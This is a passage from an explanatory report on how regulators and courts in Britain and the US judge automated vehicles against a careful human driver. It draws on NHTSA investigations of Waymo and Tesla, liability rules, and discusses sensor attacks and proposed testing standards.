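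NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025 without further action. According to Shepardson, it cited its analysis of the data and two recalls, one of which followed a collision with a utility pole. According to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, it had by then found 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury. The closure does not establish that the cars now avoid gates as reliably as people do. Waymo claims only that the update made such collisions significantly less likely.

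NHTSA does not always rely on a comparison with drivers. It closed an investigation into a Tesla feature for moving a car remotely because the incidents were infrequent and minor, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). Tesla had also updated the feature, including its response to gates. A competent driver might have avoided all of these incidents, but the agency based its decision on the low risk.

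### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that perceives the road only through cameras and that a driver must supervise. In October 2024, after four crash reports, NHTSA opened an investigation into how well FSD coped with poor visibility. By the time the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another.

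The alleged defect concerns the *degradation detection system*, software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. Tesla introduced the system in 2021, when it began removing radar from its cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, failed to alert the driver until immediately before the crash, or both. In some crashes, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

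Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The company's analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla also said in April 2025 that a new technique, direct photon counting, eliminated the effect of glare on its cameras. Almost a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars.

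In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2 July 2026), NHTSA asked for the timing of each step from when fog or dust comes into view to when FSD hands control back to the driver, including how long the system takes to recognise the problem and then to issue an alert. These delays matter because the driver also needs time to react. The first UN driver model allows 1.15 seconds before braking starts, so by that measure an alert one second before impact comes too late for any braking.

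NHTSA also asked how far away the sensors can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions the system cannot recognise. It requested counts of correct warnings, false alarms and missed detections, and an account of what Tesla gave up when it reduced false alarms. A system that warns about every low sun will annoy drivers until they ignore the warnings, but raising its threshold makes it more likely to fail to warn when the camera is blinded. NHTSA also asked about a 2024 update that changed the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound.

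Other questions were about what drivers believe the system can do. Tesla had claimed on social media that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and NHTSA asked whether the claim matched the system's intended and demonstrated capabilities.

NHTSA (2026) says the engineering analysis is meant to assess whether FSD can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver with enough time to respond. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, with a possible extension. The case still appears to be open, as an October 2026 chronology in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* lists no recall or closing decision. It puts the number of vehicles now under investigation at about 3.2 million.

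### When the driver cannot see either

In the Tesla case, NHTSA has not claimed that a competent driver would have seen what FSD missed, which would be hard to prove. Low sun can dazzle a person as well as a camera, and thick dust hides the car in front from both. As in Rober's fog test, the result of the comparison depends largely on whether it includes the choice of speed.

The Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users, tells drivers to keep to a speed at which they can stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. A driver with the delays and braking of the first UN driver model could stop for a stationary car from about 66 mph when they can see 100 m ahead, from about 42 mph at 50 m, and from just over 25 mph at 25 m. These are limits for a dry road, and a careful driver would leave a margin.

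The same calculation works for a camera. If FSD can recognise a stationary car in fog only within 50 m, it is driving too fast at 70 mph, because it would need about 110 m to stop. This compares the car with the conduct of a careful driver, who would drive slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. The car's own detection distance is enough to judge whether it did the same, so nobody has to measure what a person could see in that fog.

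The people in the Teslas are a poor guide to what a competent driver would have done. They were responsible for supervising FSD and did not prevent the crashes, but NHTSA suspects they may not have known that the software's view was impaired or that they had to intervene. The agency had found a similar problem with Autopilot, identifying 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle in its path. Its account of those crashes describes disengaged drivers encountering hazards beyond Autopilot's capabilities. A driver who has stopped watching may miss an object that an attentive driver would see.

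Caution also matters in clear weather when an object is hidden. In January 2026 a Waymo vehicle near an elementary school struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. A competent driver might not have seen the child any sooner, but might have been going slowly enough to stop, or at least to hit the child less hard. NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the likely presence of children.

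### Traffic infractions in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses human driving as a comparison in its rules for vehicles already on the road. Broadly, under section 44, an authorised vehicle commits a *traffic infraction* if, while driving itself, it does something that would be an offence or lead to a penalty charge if a person were in control.

Careless driving is one such offence, so this definition relies on the competent and careful driver of the 1988 Act. After a car drove into a gate, officials would have to ask whether a person driving the same way would have fallen below the expected standard. They could also consider the car's speed on the approach, because driving too fast in fog can itself be careless.

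It is less clear what the imagined person knows. The 1988 Act takes account of circumstances known to the accused as well as those a competent driver should have noticed. Suppose a car's lidar detects a chain too thin for a driver to see, and the car hits it. If officials treat the lidar data as part of what the imagined person knows, the car has driven carelessly. If they assume that person has only the view through the windscreen, it may not have. Officials again have to choose between the two kinds of comparison, but here the sensor gives the car an advantage.

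Some offences do not require carelessness. A careful driver who breaks the speed limit is still speeding, so a car that speeds because of a convincing counterfeit sign may commit an infraction even though the human-equivalence rule would excuse it. Authorities could still consider that the sign would have fooled people when they choose a sanction.

The Act gives the minister several *in-use sanctions*, which apply after a vehicle has been authorised. The minister can impose a financial penalty on the company responsible for the vehicle, or order it to correct a failing or provide redress for harm. In serious cases the minister can restrict, suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. The draft safety principles could inform these decisions, since the Department for Transport expects them to help in judging whether a vehicle met the standard in a particular collision. But the authorisation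 scheme is not yet running, so nobody knows how strictly ministers will apply the comparison.

### Compensation and the computer driver

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle is liable if the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself and someone suffers damage as a result. The vehicle need only be a partial cause, and the victim does not have to prove that anyone drove carelessly or that a competent driver would have avoided the accident. An injured cyclist can therefore claim whether the car obeyed a perfect counterfeit sign or ignored a stop sign with tape on it.

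The insurer may pay less if the victim was partly to blame, and a policy can exclude some claims by an insured person who made prohibited software changes or failed to install safety-critical updates. Neither exclusion covers tape on a sign. After paying, the insurer can seek to recover the money from others who are legally responsible, such as the manufacturer or the person who applied the tape. A claim against the manufacturer may depend on whether the perception system was defective, and evidence that every careful driver could read the sign would help show that it was.

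In the United States, a person who sues the manufacturer of a self-driving car may have to prove a product defect, which can require expensive expert evidence about the software. In their 2023 article *Winning the Imitation Game*, law professor William Widen and automated vehicle safety engineer Philip Koopman proposed a simpler claim. The law would recognise a "computer driver" that owes other road users the same duty of care as a human driver, and the manufacturer would be responsible if the computer driver breached that duty. The court would compare the car's behaviour with that of a reasonable human driver. If the car drove into a clearly visible gate, the victim would not need to explain which part of the software had failed.

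A main objection to comparing an automated vehicle with a competent human driver after a failure is that it judges the vehicle by its worst errors. Manufacturers whose vehicles prevent many crashes could still be sued over a few errors that no human would make, and they might then delay a technology that saves lives. Widen and Koopman reply that a good record does not excuse a negligent human driver, and they see no reason to treat a computer driver more leniently.

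The reply is convincing about compensation, since the person injured at a junction gains nothing from crashes the fleet avoided elsewhere. It is less helpful to a regulator deciding whether to suspend the whole fleet, because the people who would have used those cars may drive themselves instead. The proposal also protects victims of attacks less fully than the British insurance rule does. If a counterfeit sign would have fooled a reasonable driver, the computer driver has not been negligent, and the victim would need some other basis for a claim.

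### Evidence about deliberate attacks

NHTSA does not attribute any of the Waymo or Tesla incidents described here to a deliberate attack on the sensors. This is weak evidence of how the cars would cope with one, because it may only mean that few people have tried. The same limitation applies to Waymo's mileage figures.

Even successful attacks may go unreported, because a car that misreads a stop sign often crosses an empty junction without harm. If one misreading in 20 ends in a crash, as in the earlier invented example, a fleet could misread 13 taped signs and still have a 51% chance of no crash. According to NHTSA, limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led the company to under-report even ordinary crashes in poor visibility.

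Investigators can sometimes infer how common an ordinary failure is from the distance a fleet has driven. After a Waymo vehicle passed a stopped school bus, NHTSA concluded that similar incidents had likely happened before, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. School buses stop in much the same way every day, so more miles mean more chances for the same error. Attacks don't occur at a steady rate per mile, and they could become common within days if someone published a method.

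A review can still provide strong evidence about a past attack. If the tape is still on the sign, investigators can photograph it, replay the recorded camera images through the software and show the scene to drivers who don't know about the crash. If most of them read the sign correctly and the software repeats its error, the car has violated the human-equivalence rule. An infrared attack would be harder to prove, because the sign looks clean once the attacker has left. Investigators would need the original camera images, because if the log recorded only "speed limit sign", the attack would look like an ordinary software error.

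Repairs after a review can also come too late. Waymo finished updating its fleet just over two years after the first chain or gate collision that NHTSA cited. Nobody is known to have been trying to cause those collisions, whereas an attacker with a pattern that works on one car could put it on signs across a city in one night.

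## Whether human equivalence is too weak or too strong

Some critics find human equivalence too weak because it makes no allowance for shared software, which human drivers don't have and which could let an attacker fool every car of one model in a single night. They also object to the errors the standard excuses. Others find it too strong because it might require protection that no engineer knows how to guarantee, or keep a vehicle off the road that would prevent many crashes.

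### Errors that better sensors would prevent

Under the human-equivalence rule, a car may miss whatever a careful driver would miss. If most careful drivers would hit a painted wall like Mark Rober's, the rule excuses a camera-only car that hits it too, even though a lidar would have detected a solid surface across the road.

Some people who answered the government's 2025 call for evidence objected that the legal standard was unambitious for machines that detect objects better than people and don't get distracted, according to the Department for Transport's summary of the 80 responses. In public workshops described in the department's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), non-drivers in Leicester expected an automated vehicle to react correctly to a road sign even when something obscured it, which they did not expect of a careful and competent human.

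However, not all automated vehicles have better senses than people. Other respondents to the call for evidence pointed out that camera-based systems especially can be badly equipped for poor weather. Requiring every vehicle to detect what a lidar can detect would in practice mean requiring manufacturers to fit lidar. The excuse also covers fewer cases than it seems to if the comparison includes the choice of speed, since a careful driver slows down in fog.

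A standard of human equivalence still permits some errors. A careful driver at a sensible speed might hit a thin chain across an unlit driveway. If an affordable sensor would have detected the chain, the limits of human eyesight are a poor reason to accept the same crash from an automated system.

### Disguises that fool people too

The rule also excuses a car that obeys a perfect counterfeit sign. A human driver may have no information except the sign, but a car could compare it with a stored map or with reports from other vehicles. The Leicester non-drivers expected automated vehicles to have up-to-date traffic maps and to share the information they collect about the road.

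Checking signs against a map can go wrong because real signs change too. Under the first draft safety principle, vehicles should comply with temporary restrictions such as roadworks. A car that always followed its map over a new sign would ignore counterfeits, but it would also ignore a genuine 30 limit that workers had just put up.

When the map and the sign show different speed limits, a simple compromise is to follow the lower one. If the map shows 30 and the sign shows 80, the car drives at 30. An attacker could still slow the car down with a false 20 sign, but that is usually much less dangerous. The car can therefore do better than a deceived driver with little downside, but under the human-equivalence rule its manufacturer has no reason to add this safeguard.

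This weakness may grow as software improves. Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on more robust classifiers often also mislead people, so a larger share of the attacks that still work could be exempt under the rule.

### The same error in every vehicle

Suppose a town has 100 road signs and 1,000 drivers, who each pass every sign once a day. They misread signs 1% of the time, at random, perhaps because of a moment's glare. In another town, 1,000 vehicles with identical software each pass 100 similar signs once a day and always misread the same one.

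| | 1,000 drivers | 1,000 identical vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Misreadings a day | About 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Misreadings at a typical sign | About 10 | 0 |
| Misreadings at the worst sign | About 20 | 1,000 |
| Misreadings a day if an attacker makes five more signs look like the vehicles' problem sign | About 1,000 | 6,000 |

The average error rates of the automated system and the human drivers match only until somebody exploits the pattern in the system's errors. An attacker who finds a sign that the system misreads can fool every automated vehicle that passes it, and can then copy whatever causes the error onto other signs. The drivers' errors have no pattern to copy, assuming that drivers can read the altered signs as easily as the unaltered ones.

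The excess failure rate does not distinguish the fleet from a human driver either, because it is the same for both. A reference driver reads the vehicles' problem sign correctly 99% of the time, so the fleet's excess failure rate is 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.99%. Comparing one driver with another also gives 0.99%, because their errors are independent.

Applying the human-equivalence rule to each sign separately reveals the problem, because nearly all drivers can read the sign that every vehicle misreads. The rule is less helpful when a disguise fools only some people. A tester would probably excuse a car for an error that 60% of drivers also make, even though 400 of the 1,000 drivers would read that sign correctly and none of the vehicles would.

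Some respondents to the call for evidence raised this concern, saying that automated vehicles vary less than people and so might be consistently wrong in certain situations. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) warns of *common-cause failures*, in which a single cause, such as a faulty update or a power cut that affects traffic signals, makes many vehicles fail together. Forecasts that treat failures as random and independent can then be badly wrong.

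Shared software also makes errors easier to correct, since one update can improve every vehicle. If the manufacturer in the example repairs the software after 50 days, the fleet will have made 50,000 misreadings, as many as the drivers. It will then make none, while the drivers continue to make 1,000 a day. This is a strong argument for shared software when errors are accidental. With the five altered signs, however, the fleet makes 300,000 misreadings before the repair. The drivers take 300 days to make as many, and by then the attacker may have found another pattern.

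Real traffic would also include several makes of vehicle, which limits the damage an attack can do. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, two attacks hid a stop sign from one commercial car but had no effect on the other car that could recognise stop signs.

### Disturbances that a driver would never notice

Under the same-scene reading of the rule, a car must not be misled by infrared light on a sign or laser pulses aimed at its lidar, because a driver looking at the same road would not notice them. People are immune to these attacks only because they lack the senses the attacks target. The comparison is lopsided, because the car gets no credit when visible glare would dazzle a driver but leaves its lidar unaffected.

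No known method guarantees such broad resistance. Researchers can sometimes prove that a classifier's answer will stay the same if a picture changes by no more than a small, stated amount. But the proof does not cover larger changes or other kinds of attack, and tests cover only attacks somebody has thought of. Even the best classifier in Bartoldson and colleagues' study correctly classified only 74% of small pictures under the standard attack.

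Engineers and manufacturers expressed similar doubts about the legal standard to the House of Commons Transport Committee for its 2023 report on self-driving vehicles. David Wong of the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders said it was quite difficult to make a system robust enough for reasonable edge cases, though he was confident engineers could do it with enough time and resources. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor at the University of Warwick, thought it would be difficult to turn "competent and careful" into something engineers could implement. Neither comment was about attacks, but cases chosen by an attacker are likely to be harder than those that arise by chance.

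These doubts matter less if the vehicle can comply without interpreting everything correctly. It could also detect that something is wrong and slow down. Paul Newman of Oxbotica, a company that makes self-driving software, described a design of this kind to the committee. The software first detects an object and its movement, and keeps the car safe if the object behaves unpredictably. It determines only later whether the object is a cyclist or a horse. An attack that changes the label would do much less harm to such a car, but an attack that erases the object from the data could still be dangerous.

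Fairness is also a good reason to require a safe response to invisible attacks. A pedestrian whom a human driver would have seen should not lose that protection because the manufacturer chose a sensor that responds to infrared light. But fairness does not make a perfect response possible, and caution creates its own risks. If a car stops whenever its sensors disagree, anyone with the right laser can stop it, and a few dozen stopped cars could block a town centre.

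### A safer fleet that breaks the rule

Suppose human driving in one area causes 100 crashes a year, and an automated fleet covering the same miles would cause 30. Careful drivers would also have had 20 of those 30 crashes, but they would have avoided the other 10, in which the cars drove into objects in plain view. Applied strictly, the human-equivalence rule would bar the fleet because of these 10 crashes, and the area would have 70 more crashes a year than with the fleet.

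Koopman and Widen attribute to Kalra and Groves (2017) the argument that even a 10% improvement on human drivers would justify deploying automated vehicles. The Department for Transport uses similar reasoning when it warns that a higher standard would delay the safety benefits.

Whether the fleet meets the standard in the 2024 Act depends on how many crashes careful and competent drivers would have had, which the example does not give. The 100 crashes include those of drunk, tired and careless drivers. If the 20 shared crashes are among the 100, the fleet avoids the other 80. If careful and competent drivers would have had at least 10 of those 80, their total would be 30 or more, and the fleet, with 30 crashes, would be at least as safe. If they would have had only 5, their total would be 25, and the fleet would fall short of the Act's standard even though it would prevent 70 crashes a year.

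Koopman and Widen argue that a net reduction in harm is necessary but not sufficient. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths, but whose remaining victims are all children getting on or off a school bus. The 10 unusual crashes could also mainly harm one group of people. The sixth draft principle says vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users.

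A low total can also hide a poor computer driver. New vehicles often have safety equipment, such as automatic emergency braking, that many older ones lack. If people driving the same new vehicles would have had only 25 crashes, the automation has added 5, and the apparent benefit comes from the equipment. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*. They cite an analysis estimating that early adopters of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with the feature on than with it off.

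This is a good reason to investigate the 10 crashes, but not necessarily to keep the fleet off the road. A regulator can treat a violation as a fault to repair, as NHTSA did with Waymo's collisions with gates and chains. If the repair takes six months, the fleet has about 15 crashes in that time, compared with 50 for human drivers. This comparison is much less reassuring about attacks, because the 30 crashes happen on roads where nobody is trying to cause one, and an attacker who understood the 10 unusual crashes might be able to cause many more.

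### How safe people want automated vehicles to be

Before Parliament passed the Act, a Transport Committee report called the government's proposed standard "too weak and too vague" and asked for a clearer, more demanding threshold, according to Highways News' *Government rejects claims driverless safety rules are “too weak and too vague”*. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety was among the witnesses who wanted a tougher standard. Automotive World reported that Thatcham Research, the motor insurers' research centre, also supported one. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders agreed with the government's ambition but said the standard's wording lacked clear legal meaning. The government rejected the committee's criticism.

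The same disagreement reappeared in the 2025 call for evidence, in which 58 respondents commented on the implications of an "equivalent" standard. Some thought it suggested that the government accepted the current number of road deaths and serious injuries. They also worried that the public would not accept automated vehicles unless they were significantly safer than human drivers. One suggestion was to require them to be 10 times safer. Others thought the proposed standard was realistic, or wanted it as a minimum that the government would reassess as the technology developed.

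Respondents who saw drawbacks in a higher standard expected longer checks, higher costs and fewer companies in the market. The department doesn't say how many people took each position, and none of the 65 organisations that responded was from academia. The responses are therefore a better guide to the arguments than to the balance of opinion.

The public workshops involved 84 people from Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. In a survey beforehand, 38% thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles, and afterwards 73% did. Much of this increase probably came from a chart that placed the careful and competent driver above the average one.

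Participants disagreed about how high the human standard was. Some thought it should mean the top 5% of drivers, while one thought that half of all drivers already met it. Some rural drivers said that automated vehicles should "make no mistakes", though they accepted that risk would remain in mixed traffic. The sample was not nationally representative, so the findings describe only the people who took part.

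Other research also suggests that people want a large improvement. Ed Houghton of DG Cities, one of the organisations behind the workshops, had told the Transport Committee that people in DG Cities' earlier research wanted automated vehicles to be twice or 10 times as safe before they would use them. Koopman and Widen report that Liu and colleagues (2018) found that people might tolerate vehicles four to five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept them only after a hundredfold improvement. The fleet with 30 crashes instead of 100 is only 3.3 times as safe. Without its 10 unusual crashes it would be 5 times as safe, so eliminating the errors no careful driver would make could be enough to make it tolerable.

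Wanting machines to be safer is different from judging them more harshly for the same mistake. Some respondents to the call for evidence believed that society accepts human errors more readily than machine errors, but that was their opinion. Researchers could test this directly by describing the same crash to two groups and telling only one that a machine was driving.

The workshops suggest that people may also expect too much of the hypothetical human driver. When participants discussed road incidents, they rarely found enough mitigating circumstances to excuse the driver, and said that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the incident. One Leicester non-driver instead wanted automated cars to be treated as leniently as people, because nobody would ban all human drivers after one accident. If testers used public opinion to decide what a careful driver would have seen, they would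 probably overestimate the driver, so experiments on real drivers are a better basis for the human-equivalence rule.

### Stricter duties for better sensors

One possible amendment would keep human equivalence as a minimum and add stricter duties where a vehicle's sensors exceed human sight. A car with lidar would have to detect an unlit obstacle from as far away as its lidar allowed, even if no human driver could see it at that distance.

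Two industry bodies, the Automotive Electronic Systems Innovation Network (AESIN) and Intelligent Transport Systems UK (ITS UK), have proposed tests that would suit this approach. In their *Joint AESIN & ITS UK Response to the call for evidence* (2026), they say that authorisation should require declared and verified thresholds for each kind of sensor, such as for a radar's resilience to interference or a lidar's performance in bad weather. They also say the vehicle should detect when conditions exceed what its sensors can handle, and respond safely.

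Such tests need track time and weather equipment, but no human volunteers. As before, showing 95% reliability takes 59 runs without a miss. Testing five kinds of object in three kinds of weather, by day and by night, makes 30 combinations, or 1,770 runs. At 10 minutes each, these would take about 295 hours for each vehicle model. AESIN and ITS UK also want some physical tests repeated whenever an update changes how well the vehicle perceives.

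A duty that depends on the sensors fitted to the car penalises manufacturers for fitting good ones. Requiring every car to detect an unlit obstacle from a given distance would avoid this, but may in effect prescribe the hardware. Better sensors also do little about a counterfeit sign, because a lidar would detect a flat, solid, sign-shaped object where a sign might well be. Every vehicle with the same software would also still make the same errors.

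### A limit on excess failures, weighted by harm

A regulator could instead allow some excess failures and give each kind a weight according to the harm it might cause:

weighted excess failure rate = total of (number of excess failures of each kind × its harm weight) ÷ all scenes

Suppose misreading a parking sign has a weight of 1 and missing a pedestrian a weight of 100. In a test of 2,000 scenes, a system with 60 excess failures, all on parking signs, scores 60/2,000, or 0.03. A system that misreads 10 parking signs and misses one pedestrian scores 110/2,000, or 0.055, so it does worse despite making far fewer errors. A limit on this weighted score could allow the safer fleet to operate if its 10 unusual crashes were not especially severe.

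The most serious errors would be the most expensive to test for, because the limits on their rates would have to be very low. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than one in 100,000 of the pedestrians whom a driver would see, a tester needs about 300,000 scenes without such a miss. In practice, most of these scenes would have to be simulated, with physical tests to check that the simulations are realistic. Testing human drivers would add relatively little to the cost.

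Somebody would also have to choose the weights. techUK has told the government that no single metric will work for all automated vehicles in all operating conditions, and a weight that suits a motorway may well be wrong for a shopping street.

The weighted rate is still an average, so it cannot distinguish 1,000 scattered errors from 1,000 errors at one sign. A separate cap on the error rate at each sign would help. For any sign that careful drivers can read, the cap might be 5% of approaches. Showing that a vehicle meets this cap would take 59 correct approaches to each sign, and the test could not include signs that an attacker has not yet made. The average could also hide failures concentrated on one group, such as wheelchair users, unless the regulator set a limit for each group.

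### A security requirement for invisible attacks

Attacks that people cannot see could have a separate requirement that does not refer to human drivers. It would describe an attacker's equipment, distance from the vehicle and knowledge of its software. The vehicle would have to stay safe against any attacker within those limits, either by reading the scene correctly or by recognising the disturbance and slowing down. Engineers could test this requirement, whereas a guarantee of safety against every attack is impossible. Nobody would need to imagine what a driver with a lidar would see.

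The draft principles leave cyber resilience to other parts of the framework, so this requirement would probably belong there too. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, has already included minimum requirements for both safety and security indicators in a report that drew on a 2017 workshop.

The tests would need specialists who can build attacks as well as run them, though the published infrared and lidar attacks offer some starting points. Six kinds of attack, each run 59 times by day and 59 times by night, would take 708 runs. That is fewer runs than the sensor tests require, but the specialists would probably need weeks to adapt each attack to a new vehicle, and might have to start again after a major update.

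A vehicle that passed could still fail against an attack published the next day. The regulator would also have to define "cannot see", because some people notice even small image changes. The human-equivalence rule, with its difficulties, would still apply to visible stickers and counterfeit signs.

If cars respond to an attack by slowing down or stopping and asking a remote operator for help, an attacker who disturbs many cars at once can block the road and overwhelm the operators. AESIN and ITS UK want remote assistance kept to the most critical cases, partly because malicious interference could affect a whole fleet. A security requirement would therefore need to limit how many vehicles one attacker can stop, which is difficult to measure with a single car on a test track.
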